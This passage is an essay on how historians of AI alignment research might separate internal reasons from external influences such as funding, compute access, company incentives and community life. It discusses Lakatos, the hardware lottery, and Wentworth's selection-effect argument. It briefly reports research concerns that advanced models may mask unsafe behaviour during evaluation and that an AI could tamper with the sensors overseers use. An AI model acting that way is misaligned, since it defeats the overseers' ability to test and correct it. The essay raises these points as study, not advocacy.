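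Shahryari finds a contradiction in Bloor's position. Bloor criticized rationalists for using two types of cause, explaining good beliefs by reasons and bad ones by social causes. But he also wrote that "epistemic factors are really social factors", meaning that reasons and evidence are themselves social. If so, a follower of Lakatos who explains beliefs this way uses only social causes, and Bloor's criticism does not apply.

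Shahryari offers two main repairs. Bloor could say that reasons and other social causes lie at different levels, and that rationalists stop at a shallow level when they approve of a belief and look deeper when they don't. Or he could say that social factors make up only part of a good reason, but then he would have to say what the rest is. Shahryari thinks the second repair has fewer problems. The first may be more useful to a historian, because it turns symmetry into a rule about when to stop looking for causes. Under that rule, a historian who asks why the grant team's funder liked the agenda should also ask why the evidence team trusted the experiments.

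### Rational judgement needs institutions

Bloor thought reasons were social because any body of evidence fits more than one theory. An observation supports a theory only given certain assumptions, which scientists learn from their training and from one another.

Iseda's *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* discusses a dispute over how far this goes. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, the faint radiation that Einstein's theory predicts from moving bodies. Other physicists tried and failed to repeat the result, and by 1975 they agreed that something had been wrong with his experiment. The sociologist Harry Collins saw a circular problem. Physicists must know whether there are waves to detect before they can tell whether a detector works, but they need a working detector to know whether there are waves. Collins concluded from interviews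 that they had broken out of this circle partly by judging the experimenters on such things as their honesty, their reputation for running a large laboratory and even their nationality.

Franklin, a critic of Collins, replied that there were enough scientific reasons to reject Weber's result. Weber had blamed the other teams' signal processing, but some of them tried his method and still found nothing. Weber also admitted an error in his data analysis. Collins answered that he had never called the physicists unreasonable, and that reasonableness is itself "a social category". By then their positions were closer than they had seemed, since Franklin's reasons existed only because other laboratories had the money and the motive to repeat Weber's work.

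Iseda concludes that because science is a collective activity, its rationality must have some basis in its institutions, and that sociologists should look for it. Sociologists would try to explain why one country had far less crime than others, and they could also ask why science is so good at producing and controlling new phenomena. The philosopher David Hull proposed one such explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He held that scientists mainly want credit from other scientists, and that they do better in their own research if they are good at judging relevant work by others. A community of ambitious people can therefore produce reliable results without anyone setting out to be rational.

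A defender of the asymmetric view could say that reasons explain success and that institutions are only background conditions, like the oxygen every fire needs. This is plausible when the institutions stay the same. But if one field pays people to repeat experiments and another does not, that difference may explain why researchers in the first field are more often right. So premise 4 may be true, and social causes may explain failures, but it does not follow that they explain only failures.

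### Why some beliefs succeed

The sociologist Stephen Cole made the opposite complaint, that the constructivists, who hold that scientists construct knowledge socially, had "no convincing way to explain why some ideas win out". Iseda connects this to a question constructivists are often asked, which is why aeroplanes fly if scientific facts are social constructions. An engineer who replaced aerodynamics with crystal-ball gazing would not get a plane off the ground. Iseda accepts that rational and irrational beliefs need the same type of explanation, but adds that we must still be able to tell good beliefs from bad ones. The symmetry principle, as sociologists usually read it, hides this difference.

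This is more damaging the more strictly a historian applies the principle. Collins advised sociologists to treat the natural world "as though it did not affect our perception of it". A historian who followed that advice could never write that researchers adopted a training method because it worked. Bloor disagreed with Collins. He told Briatte that the criticism that sociologists ignore evidence might fit some isolated remarks by Collins but did not fit the strong programme.

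For Bloor, an experimental result can be one of the causes of a belief. But people on both sides of a dispute have often seen the same result, in which case the result alone cannot explain why only some of them were persuaded. The symmetry principle applies to beliefs, not to the flight of a plane, which aerodynamics can explain. The hard cases lie in between, where a method works, people see that it works, and more of them adopt it. A history that left out the fact that the method works would omit one of the main causes of its adoption.

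### Nanay's two kinds of priority

The philosopher Bence Nanay holds that historians need both kinds of history. In *Rational Reconstruction Reconsidered* (2010), Nanay argued that the history of scientific thought supervenes on the history of scientists without reducing to it. This means that the thought could not have developed differently unless the scientists had also thought or acted differently. The scientists could, however, have acted differently without changing any theory, for example by posting a letter a day later.

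*Internal History versus External History* (Nanay 2017) extends this to history in general and redefines the terms. External history becomes every observable event of a given kind in a given place and period, recorded or not. Internal history becomes a chain of unobservable events that explain one another, such as changes in a language's grammar or in a scientific theory. External history is "metaphysically prior" because internal history supervenes on it.

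This kind of priority does not determine which history explains more. Many philosophers think that mental states supervene on physical ones, but few conclude that physical explanations come first. In Nanay's example, a scientist accepts a theory and may take for granted a claim it implies without ever stating that claim. The theory explains this easily, but a record of what she said and did would not.

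Internal history also affects which questions a historian asks. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin's theory of natural selection. He argued that offspring blend their parents' traits, so any useful variation would be diluted before selection could build on it. Darwin wrote two years later that Jenkin's paper had been of "more real use to me than any other essay or review". On the standard account, the objection was sound given what Darwin believed about inheritance, so historians ask why he held those mistaken beliefs. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought Jenkin had missed the point by treating variation as a departure from a fixed type, an idea Darwin had abandoned. If Mayr is right, historians should instead ask why Darwin did not dismiss the objection.

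This supports Lakatos's claim that internal history sets the problems for external history, but it does not support the arationality assumption. On the standard account, Darwin responded reasonably to a sound objection, yet there is still something to explain. Nanay's metaphysical claim does not favour the sociologists either, because external history in the 2017 sense includes everything that scientists visibly do, including careful experiments as well as grant applications.

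### What a historian of alignment may say

Under the asymmetric view, a historian can write, "We grew because we were right, they grew because they were funded." Strictly, "because we were right" should be "because we had good reasons", since an agenda's later success cannot explain why people joined it earlier. The historian should also state the standard by which the reasons were good and show that people acted on them at the time. But the historian need not ask who funded "us", or examine "their" reasons more than is needed to reject them, so if both agendas had rich funders, readers might never learn it.

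The symmetric view requires the historian to ask what convinced each side and who funded its work. If the answers show that experiments drew most people to one agenda and salaries drew most people to the other, the historian can say so, but must not infer the causes from which agenda turned out to be right. Freedman would also allow the historian to call these different types of cause, if there is evidence of the standards people held, such as a project they gave up when a result went against them.

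On Nanay's account, the historian also has to judge how strong the arguments were. Suppose critics publish an objection to a research agenda and half its researchers leave. A historian who thinks the objection was decisive will ask why the other half stayed, and may look to their salaries and friendships. One who thinks it was weak will ask why anyone left, and may look to salaries elsewhere.

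## Which influences on alignment research count as external

Historians who suspect that researchers left an agenda for external reasons usually look at four things: who paid for the work, what the companies wanted, who had access to computing power and the best models, and which circles researchers belonged to. People call all four external because none of them is a result or an argument, but each can also change what researchers know, so by Lakatos's definition they are not always external. A grant, for example, can pay for an experiment that changes researchers' minds.

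### A test for externality

The test applies to one decision at a time, such as a team's decision to drop an agenda or a foundation's decision to fund it. Call the decision D, the circumstance that may have influenced it C, and the evidence and arguments that the deciders had E. C is an internal influence on D if three conditions hold:

1. C changed E, by producing a result or an argument or by bringing one to the deciders' attention.
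2. The change in E made the difference to D. If C had happened but the evidence had come out the other way, they would have decided differently.
3. The historian's methodology counts that change in E as a good reason for D.

C is an external influence if it made a difference to D in any other way. Usually C affected D by some route other than the evidence, as when a team drops an agenda because its grant has run out. If only the third condition fails, people did respond to evidence, but in a way that is unreasonable by the standards of the methodology, and a historian with another methodology may judge their response reasonable. The same circumstance can also be both an internal and an external influence.

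The second condition is the hardest to check because it concerns something that did not happen. Historians can look for people who got the money but saw different results, or who saw the same results but got no money.

Nanay reads Lakatos as holding that every event in the history of science has both an internal and an external description. For example, one can describe the combination of Darwin's theory of natural selection with population genetics as a merger of two theories or as particular biologists influencing one another, and both descriptions can be true. The test determines only whether the biologists' influence on one another had its effect by way of the merger of the theories.

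### Discovery, pursuit and acceptance

Philosophers have long distinguished how an idea arises (the "context of discovery") from how people defend it (the "context of justification"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, many limited their subject to justification and left discovery to psychologists and sociologists. This distinction resembles the one between external and internal, but it separates stages of research, and outside influences can affect both stages. Suppose an engineer thinks of a new oversight method because customers have complained about a chatbot. The complaints belong to discovery and have a commercial source, but they are also evidence of how the model behaves. If the company's lawyers later forbid a test that might embarrass the company, they interfere with justification without providing any evidence about the model.

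Laudan's advice about which theories to accept and which to work on depends on a different distinction. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, while pursuing it only requires thinking it worth more work. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, develop an idea of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared the choice of hypotheses to economic decisions. On this view, researchers should weigh the knowledge they expect to gain against the resources needed to gain it. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they could argue that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider would be informative whether or not the particle turned up. That was a good reason to run the experiments, even for people who did not believe the particle existed.

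High cost can be a good reason to leave a theory and work on something else, but it is no reason to think the theory false. A historian who wants to know whether money was an external influence must first find out whether people changed their beliefs or only what they worked on.

If every cost counts as internal, a researcher who moved for a higher salary can say that staying was too expensive, and nothing is external any more. Duerr and Fischer avoid this problem by measuring costs and benefits in terms of qualities such as explanatory power and coherence. A looser rule may be enough for alignment research, one that counts the cost of obtaining the knowledge as internal but excludes what the researcher personally gains from the choice.

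### A funder withdraws

Suppose a foundation asks outside reviewers to assess a research agenda. The reviewers find the results thin, the foundation stops funding the agenda, and two years later most of the researchers have left.

The foundation's decision was internal if better results would have led it to renew, and if its methodology allows it to abandon an agenda because of thin results. The researchers' decisions to leave were separate. Some may have read the reviews and agreed. Others may have thought the reviewers were wrong but left because they needed an income, and for them the influence was external. A historian can still explain the agenda's decline internally, through the foundation's decision, without claiming that its researchers changed their minds.

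Much depends on what the reviewers meant by "thin", since Lakatos was more patient with slow programmes than Laudan was. Even if the reviewers described three slow years accurately, by Lakatos's rules the foundation could have mistaken a young programme for a degenerating one.

A funding cut is also weaker evidence of a negative judgement than it seems. Penn and Bauer, in a forthcoming paper on which projects deserve support, treat decisions about dividing resources as part of "dynamic trajectories of support", not as fixed judgements of worth. A foundation may reduce one agenda's share because another has become more promising. It may also have decided before commissioning the reviews, so a historian should check whether it ever renewed a grant after bad reviews or ended one after good ones.

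### Findings that nobody publishes

Suppose a company runs ten studies of its own safety method and publishes only the four that came out well. Outside researchers read them and adopt the method. Their decision passes the test because they responded sensibly to new evidence. The company's decision to withhold the other six studies fails because the company wanted to protect its sales. A historian who examined only the outsiders' reasoning would find nothing wrong with it and would miss why it misled them.

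Outside checks could expose this kind of selection, but they seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small, so the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. The result suggests that readers would often have no way of noticing if companies hid bad findings, though it does not show that companies do this.

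Critics of company research often object to its motive. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes one of them, Dai, who wrote that because of financial incentives "alignment work often turns into product development in disguise". That may well be true, and it would be an external explanation of why a company chose certain problems. But the resulting methods could still work, which would give other researchers an internal reason to adopt them.

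Some groups instead withhold findings because they fear that others would use them to build dangerous systems, as MIRI did for a time. They choose what to withhold by how dangerous it is, not by how flattering it is, although the two may go together. If methods that work are more dangerous than methods that fail, outsiders will see mostly failures, and the agenda will look worse than it is. Outsiders who then leave are responding reasonably to the public record, though unpublished results may give insiders equally good reason to stay.

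Lakatos's rules fit this case badly because he judged programmes by their public record. Secrecy can be the rational choice under a methodology that gives weight to preventing harm. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, meant to reconcile openness with the risk of misuse and with commercial confidentiality. But until the secret results become public, a historian cannot tell whether the insiders had good reasons to stay.

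### Experiments that need a frontier model

A university group suspects that a certain kind of deception appears only in the most capable models. It cannot get access to one, so it turns to a question it can study on small models. The group has learned nothing about its original hypothesis, so if people later say that the idea "didn't work out", the lack of access is an external influence on their belief. Switching questions is easier to defend than that belief, because an experiment that nobody can run yields no knowledge.

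Fischer, in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, applies the same reasoning to costly facilities such as particle colliders. Physicists argue openly about whether a new collider would be worth the money, but companies build frontier models mainly for other purposes and decide for themselves who may study them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. *After the Award* (2026) found ten publicly documented ways for academic and nonprofit researchers to get frontier models or computing power for AI, six of them run by companies that make frontier models. Successful applicants may still be unable to use an award, for instance because the account does not permit the relevant data. A company can thus limit which criticisms of its models outsiders can test, whether or not it means to.

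### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is the best-known account of how equipment affects which ideas succeed. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. The main example is deep neural networks, the many-layered networks behind today's AI. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field took decades to accept the approach. Training such a network requires huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run at the same time, and the ordinary processors of the time were bad at this. Graphics chips, made for video games, turned out to be good at it. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four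 graphics chips.

During the long neglect of neural networks, the available hardware gave researchers an internal reason to stop pursuing them, but not a good reason to conclude that the approach was a dead end. Researchers who tried to train deep networks on ordinary processors saw them fail, so it was reasonable to work on something else. But a series of essays from the early 1980s had already argued that such networks would need machines able to do many things in parallel. For anyone who knew that argument, the failures were evidence about the machines at least as much as about the idea.

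Hooker concedes that it is "hard to model the counterfactual" of how an idea would have done on other hardware. Researchers eventually found out for neural networks by running them on graphics chips, but they don't yet know for capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on the specialized chips that most researchers now use. Nobody knows whether other designs won out because they were better ideas or because they suited the available hardware.

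Later writers have made the claim more modest. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the hardware lottery changed which designs could become cheap and convenient enough to dominate, but it did not show that the losing designs were better. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers also influence hardware, and that the dominant approach shapes the tools people build. Chipmakers now design for neural networks because neural networks succeeded, so the hardware partly reflects earlier research results. The effect of extra hardware is also hard to determine. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), language-processing papers that reported ten times as many graphics chips had about 1.7 times the odds of winning an award, but newer chips made no clear difference.

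Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, had already described a subtler effect, in which a winning approach changes the standard people judge it by. They compare types of model, such as neural networks, to Lakatos's research programmes. Researchers committed to one type blame failures on too little data or computing power, much as Newtonians blamed an unseen planet. Dotan and Milli add that the comparison is loose because a type of model is not a theory.

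Their example is ImageNet, a contest in recognizing the contents of photographs. In 2012 a neural network won it with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten points better than the runner-up, and within two years nearly all the entrants were using neural networks. One research team had already won four other computer vision contests with neural networks in the previous sixteen months, with far less effect. ImageNet was different partly because it had over a million images, while an established rival contest had fewer than 20,000. The victory persuaded people that neural networks worked well, and that contests with plenty of data and computing power were the right way to test them.

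By this test, the 2012 result clearly changed the evidence, and researchers responded to it. Whether it was a good reason to switch depends on a standard that was changing at the same time. A historian applying today's standard would call the switch overdue, though one who valued good performance on small amounts of data might call it premature.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) extends Hooker's idea to benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models. Once a community thinks one class of models is best, more people work on it and tune it, and its results improve. These improvements are real evidence, but some of them come from popularity. Likewise, an alignment agenda with a hundred researchers should produce more than one with five, so a longer list of results doesn't show that it was the better choice.

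### What colleagues know and what they want to hear

Much of what any researcher knows comes from other people, so community life can be a source of evidence even though it looks like the most external of the four influences. A researcher who takes up an agenda because a friend recommends it may be relying on papers that the friend has read and she hasn't. But if she would have followed the advice even after learning that the friend had not looked at the evidence, the friendship influenced her independently of the evidence. Agreement within a group can also mislead, since five people who all rely on the same sixth person provide little more evidence than that person alone.

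Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about why the field does so little research on human participants. Some respondents doubted that such studies measure what they should, which is an internal reason if the doubts are well founded. Many lacked time, money or participants, which affects what is worth pursuing. Others reported pressure from mentors and institutions, or preferred other methods they already knew. Technical researchers tended to value human studies less and worked less often with other disciplines. Internal and external influences are hard to separate here because a researcher who has never run such a study may sincerely call the method unreliable when the real obstacle is unfamiliarity, and a survey can't easily reveal this.

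Critics quoted in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* complain that the AI safety community's proposals have "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". One would expect an insular group to converge, but also a group that had found the right answer. A historian therefore has to ask whether the community's members considered the alternatives and what objections they raised.

### Choosing research by its expected impact

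Astronomers looked for Vulcan to find out whether it existed, but many alignment researchers choose their work by how much they expect it to reduce the danger from AI. A practical aim is therefore part of their standard for choosing well. In a thesis that builds on Peirce, Nyrup defends the consequentialist view that the choice of which hypotheses to pursue should depend on its expected consequences. If the consequences that matter include preventing harm as well as gaining knowledge, reasons unrelated to truth can be good reasons to pursue a hypothesis.

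Take a researcher who switches agendas because powerful AI now seems near. Her present agenda would remove 50% of the risk but needs fifteen years. Another would remove only 5% but needs three. To keep the sums simple, assume that either will succeed if there is time. At first she thinks there is a 60% chance that powerful AI is more than fifteen years away and a 95% chance that it is more than three years away. The expected reductions in risk are:

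- long agenda: 0.60 × 50% = 30%
- short agenda: 0.95 × 5% = 4.75%

Then new AI systems do much better than she expected, and she lowers the two chances to 5% and 70%. The long agenda is now worth 5% × 50% = 2.5%, and the short one 70% × 5% = 3.5%. She switches to the short agenda, although she has learned nothing new about either agenda's ideas.

The new systems changed her evidence, and she responded to it. Historians will differ on the third condition. Lakatos's standards contain no deadlines, and a programme does not degenerate because time is short. He would have allowed her to leave, but his methodology can't explain why she left when she did, so the timing belongs to external history. By the standard of expected impact, the switch is internal. If she had become alarmed only because her friends were, and they knew no more than she did, the switch would be external by both standards.

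This standard is too permissive, because a historian with enough ingenuity could use it to make almost any choice look rational. A safety method does little good if no company will use it, so its commercial appeal becomes a reason to work on it. A funder's tastes also become a reason to choose an agenda, since one without money may never be finished.

Philosophers of science face a general version of this problem. *The new demarcation problem*, a 2022 paper by Holman and Wilholt, says that those who study the subject agree that values necessarily play a role in core areas of science, and that the remaining task is to separate legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. For a history of alignment, two limits seem reasonable. The first is that values may affect what people study and how much evidence they demand, but not what they take the evidence to show. Navaie, for instance, argues that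 the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger the more severe and irreversible a failure would be. This can justify rejecting a claim that would pass in another field, but not believing that a method works because so much depends on it. The second is that the researcher must have made the estimate before she switched, and a historian should look for a record of it from before the switch.

Even then, people can disagree about whose values belong in the standard. Dotan and Milli argue that judging models where data and computing power are plentiful favours large companies and harms privacy and the environment. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, use the term "goal lottery" for cases where incentives, circumstances or luck lead researchers to adopt goals that lack scientific, engineering or societal merit. One of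 their examples is OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which refers to outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". Because their criteria include societal merit, they can judge whether a goal is well founded on grounds that Lakatos would have ignored.

### Research that changes the systems it studies

Companies keep replacing the systems that alignment researchers study, partly with the help of methods those researchers invented, whereas Le Verrier's calculations had no effect on the planets' orbits. This makes commercial events harder to separate from evidence in alignment research than in astronomy.

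When a company launches a product such as ChatGPT to make money, the launch also shows how a model behaves when millions of people use it, including those who try to misuse it. Researchers who changed their plans because of what they saw the model do were responding to evidence, whatever the company's motive. The same launch may bring grants and jobs, which can lead people to change their plans even if they have seen nothing new. A historian can try to separate the effects of evidence and money by asking who changed their plans before the money arrived, and whether people who never received any changed theirs too.

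Research can also help make its own predictions come true. Suppose the supporters of a training method predict that it will make models more obedient and that future models will depend on it. Companies believe them and adopt the method. Neither Lakatos's rule about novel predictions nor Zahar's amendment to it allows for a theory that helps produce the facts it predicts. It seems fair to credit the supporters for predicting more obedient models, since the method might have failed however many companies tried it. But the prediction that future models will depend on the method can come true because companies believe it, just as a forecast that a bank will collapse can come true because depositors believe it.

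Evidence about AI systems can also go out of date. Navaie warns that advanced models may mask unsafe behaviour during evaluation, so that passing a test may itself be a sign of deception. If companies start building models in a new way, careful findings about the old ones may stop mattering even though nobody has refuted them. By Lakatos's standard for empirical work, the programme that produced those findings keeps the credit for its confirmed predictions, but the companies' design decisions give a researcher who cares about expected impact good reason to leave it.

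The table applies the test to the four influences.

| Influence | Internal when | External when | The methodology decides when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | A grant pays for a study and people respond to the result, or a funder withdraws because the evidence is poor | People join or leave an agenda for the money, whatever the evidence | A funder gives up on an agenda that is young and slow |
| Company incentives | A product launch or company study reveals how models behave, and researchers respond | A company withholds unfavourable findings, or researchers follow the salaries | Researchers prefer a method because companies are likely to use it |
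| Access to computing power and models | New equipment makes an experiment possible, and researchers respond to the result | People conclude that an idea is false when nobody has been able to test it | Researchers set an idea aside because testing it costs too much |
| Community life | Colleagues pass on results, arguments or informed judgements | People agree in order to keep friends or status | A group keeps results secret for fear of misuse, or informed colleagues persuade a researcher that time is short |

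## How much each kind of history explains, and how it could be measured

When both money and good results helped a research agenda grow, readers will want to know which mattered more. A historian can rarely answer with a percentage, because money does little for a hopeless idea, and a good idea makes little progress if nobody can afford to work on it. Percentages make sense when each cause adds its own separate amount, as when two people shovel sand onto a pile and each person's share can be weighed.

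### Why "60 per cent funding" may mean nothing

Suppose an agenda's yearly output equals its promise times its resources. Promise is how much a given amount of work yields, and resources are money, people and computing power. Both start at 1, so output is 1. Ten years later promise has tripled and resources have quadrupled, so output is 3 × 4 = 12, a gain of 11. The share of that gain that goes to resources depends on which factor the historian changes first:

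- Resources first: output rises from 1 to 4, so resources get 3. Tripling promise then raises it from 4 to 12, so promise gets 8.
- Promise first: output rises from 1 to 3, so promise gets 2. Quadrupling resources then raises it from 3 to 12, so resources get 9.

Of the total growth of 11, promise alone would have added 2 and resources alone would have added 3, while the remaining 6 required both. Resources therefore account for 27% of the growth if the shared 6 is left out of their share, and 82% if it is included. Better archives would not settle which figure to use, because the disagreement is about how to credit the shared growth rather than about what happened.

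A standard way to divide such a gain comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each member of a team the average of what that member adds across every order in which the team could have assembled. Here resources get (3 + 9) / 2 = 6 and promise gets (8 + 2) / 2 = 5, or about 55% and 45%. The method equally divides the 6 that required both factors.

Fairness may justify an equal split when partners share a profit, but it doesn't justify one in a historical explanation. The method also assumes that either factor could have changed while the other stayed the same, which is doubtful if one of them caused the other. And the answer depends on how finely the historian divides the causes, so listing circumstances in more detail can make ideas look less important. Suppose "resources" is split into money and computing power, each of which doubled. The agenda's output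 still rises from 1 to 12, but the changes now have six possible orders instead of two, and promise is credited with about 4.67 instead of 5.

Some questions about the example do have definite answers. If resources had not grown, output would have been 3 instead of 12. If promise had not grown, it would have been 4. These answers are compatible, but they can't be turned into shares of the gain, because the two losses, 9 and 8, add up to 17 and the whole gain was only 11. Most disputes about money in the history of alignment could be phrased as questions of this kind. A historian can ask how many people would still have been working on an agenda three years later if the funder had stayed, instead of asking what percentage of the agenda's decline was due to funding.

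Estimating how much each kind of history explains requires a measure of the field's output. Papers and researchers are easy to count, but many alignment researchers care about reducing the danger from AI, which nobody knows how to measure. Funding might greatly increase the number of papers while doing very little for safety.

### When money and results affect each other

In practice, funders often respond to results. Suppose an agenda's promise triples first, and funders notice and quadruple its resources. The Shapley average still credits resources with 6 of the 11 units gained. But the new money came only because promise rose, so in another sense promise caused the whole gain. Funding can also come first, as when a funder backs an untested idea and the grant pays for the experiments that make it look promising. To tell these cases apart, a historian needs to know when funders made their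 decisions and when they first heard of the results, which may have been months before publication.

Funding and results can also rise together because something else caused both. A more capable generation of AI models can make new experiments possible and also frighten donors into giving. If so, agendas with more funding will have more results even if the funding didn't produce them.

Sometimes either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose a team leaves its line of research after losing its grant in the same month that its main experiment fails. If the grant had continued, the team would still have left because of the experiment, and if the experiment had succeeded, it would still have left for lack of money. A historian who asks what would have happened without each cause in turn will wrongly conclude that neither made a difference. It is better to report that each was sufficient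 and that the departure was neither mainly internal nor mainly external.

### Wentworth's selection explanation

Some explanations of the field's direction do not depend on what anyone concluded. The boldest is by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theoretical approaches. His post *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most of his colleagues to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. The post assumes that most researchers work on easy problems instead of important ones, linking to other posts for the argument, and focuses on how this came about.

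Most of the explanation is a selection effect, which works in four steps:

1. New researchers take up problems of different difficulty.
2. Those who chose a hard problem have nothing to show after a few months. They give up, burn out or lose their funding.
3. Those who chose an easier problem have something to show, so they carry on and funders keep paying them.
4. Hardly anyone can measure how much either kind of work helps humanity survive, so visible progress decides who stays.

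Wentworth gives the example of two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people would rather hear something else. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another kind of work. Bob works on debate, a scalable oversight method, and stays because he produces small but tangible results.

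A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people enter the field, and half work on a hard problem and half on an easy one. Each year, 80% of those on the easy problem have the money and motivation to continue, compared with 40% of those on the hard one. After three years, about 26 people remain on the easy problem and 3 on the hard one. About 90% of those remaining work on the easy problem, even though nobody has changed their mind about which problem matters more.

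Wentworth points out that the easy problems might still be the right ones to work on. The same figures would result if the hard problem were hopeless and the funders had correctly seen this. So the selection effect explains why a field concentrates on certain problems, but it gives no reason to think they are the wrong ones.

It is also less external than it first appears. Alice left because of what she had learned about her problem. Her decision and Bob's were both rational by Laudan's standard, which favours whatever is solving problems fastest. Lakatos would have allowed Alice to stay, and he might have worried that Bob was solving only problems of his own making. Each decision can therefore belong to internal history, even though none of the researchers chose or argued for the overall result, a field with few people working on the hard problem.

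The post adds three further causes:

- **Companies choose convenient theories.** Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company, "Sam", who wants to win the race to build very powerful AI and needs a safety strategy. One thinker's theory implies that racing is incompatible with safety. Another's can be read, with some squinting, as allowing it. Sam adopts the second.
- **People flinch.** A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors, has no idea where to start, and turns back to something easier within seconds. She finds a justification afterwards.
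- **The field recruits the wrong people.** Wentworth thinks that most recruits have come through effective altruism clubs at universities, and that few of them have the technical background to make headway on the hard problems. The post recommends recruiting people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist.

These causes differ from the selection effect, which can occur even when everyone reasons well. Carol fools herself, and Sam may too. A historian would look for different evidence of each.

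### Replies to Wentworth

The claim about recruitment was the easiest to check, and the evidence went against it. A commenter with figures from MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, replied that only about 20% of its participants over roughly the last four rounds had been undergraduates. About half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups came last among the six main sources of applicants in the latest round, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an online course, LessWrong and a careers organization. These figures cover only one programme, and someone who applied on a friend's recommendation may have met that friend in a student group. But they make it unlikely that student groups are the main reason for the field's choice of problems.

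Other critics agreed that researchers prefer tractable problems but denied that this was a mistake. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that much of what Wentworth complains about "is actually correct prioritization by tractability". Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. If most of them are wrong, persistent researchers may spend years on a problem that doesn't matter or an approach that can't work. One commenter guessed that such stubbornness had done as much harm in alignment as the preference for tractable problems, which would mean that too few researchers gave up on hard problems. As evidence, the commenter pointed to leading researchers' agendas from 2018 that had since made little progress.

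The researcher Leo Gao argued that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that fields make progress anyway through a few people who do good work. Wentworth replied that the problem in alignment was that the poor work spread most successfully, not that there was so much of it. Another reply cited the history of language models, where popularity had for years been a bad guide to which work mattered. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and almost nobody noticed an early paper on how models improve with size, but this line of work turned out to be the important one.

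In the same exchange, Wentworth made an exception for interpretability. He said that most interpretability research was poor too, but that the pressures on it "don't seem too bad", and that with about ten times more time the agenda might plausibly deal with the core problems. Interpretability is one of the largest agendas in the field. If selection for easy results did not spoil it, defenders of the theory need to explain why, since interpretability researchers apply for the same grants and jobs as everyone else.

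The flinch got the least support. One commenter doubted that it happens, since the community rewards people who point out new difficulties. Others replied that they had seen it often, but their evidence was personal impressions. The claim also seems hard to disprove, because Wentworth says that someone argued out of one justification will promptly find another. This part of the explanation comes close to the kind of theory Lakatos complained about, whose defenders could accommodate anything.

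The selection effect itself had better support. One commenter had spent months on the hard version of the problem several times, alone and without funding, and burned out each time. Another, a junior researcher, had kept producing papers for longer than seemed sensible because short grants required visible progress. A third, who defended MATS against another commenter's criticism, agreed that some new researchers should have one or two years of funding without the pressure of six-month grants. These are only a few anecdotes from people who chose to comment, but the commenters were on both sides of the argument and described the same mechanism.

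A better test would follow everyone who entered the field in a given year, including those who left. If Wentworth is right, people without visible results should leave hard problems at a higher rate, even when they still think those problems are the most important. If his critics are right, most people who left should say, preferably in something written at the time, that they had come to think the problem hopeless or unimportant. Published papers can't show who is right, because people like Alice often publish nothing. Several commenters suggested that researchers write up their failures. In Navaie's small pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their own limitations, but only one met the standard for complete reporting.

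### No credit for work withheld

A researcher may have nothing to show because she failed, like Wentworth's Alice, or because she decided not to publish. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) criticized alignment researchers for helping companies build more powerful AI, and called for people more willing to give up money and prestige. A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague replied in the comments that the field does not reward such people. Others in the thread call this commenter Jan, who is almost certainly Jan Kulveit. His MATS profile page, *Jan Kulveit*, lists him as a co-founder and the principal investigator of ACS.

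According to the comment, ACS held a retreat in early 2023 at which its members discussed why language models were bad at acting on their own and what might fix this. One idea was to give the models space to work things out, as people do with pen and paper. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and went on with its theoretical work. Kulveit's point was that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken." Kulveit thought ACS might have grown and become better known if it had pursued the ideas, but instead it had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

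Nobody can check how the other version of ACS would have done, and other groups were developing similar ideas at the time. Kulveit later said in the thread that the funding trouble was in 2023–25 and that ACS had been growing reasonably fast since 2026. Another commenter put the group's total funding at about $2 million. So ACS survived its restraint, and funders did eventually support it, but for the work it showed them. The same commenter noted that anyone can claim not to have done something.

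One suggestion was to post a cryptographic hash of each withheld idea and reveal the idea once others had found it. This would prove that a group had the idea first, but not that the idea was any good. Showing that the idea was good would take writing and perhaps experiments, which is a lot of effort for something the group has decided not to use.

Kulveit described a second process, in which money and status change what people believe. Their views shift until a well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, so few people think they are helping to cause a disaster for a large salary. Cleverer people produce more sophisticated justifications. If this process is common, a historian can't find out why researchers joined a company by asking them, because they will sincerely give these justifications as their reasons.

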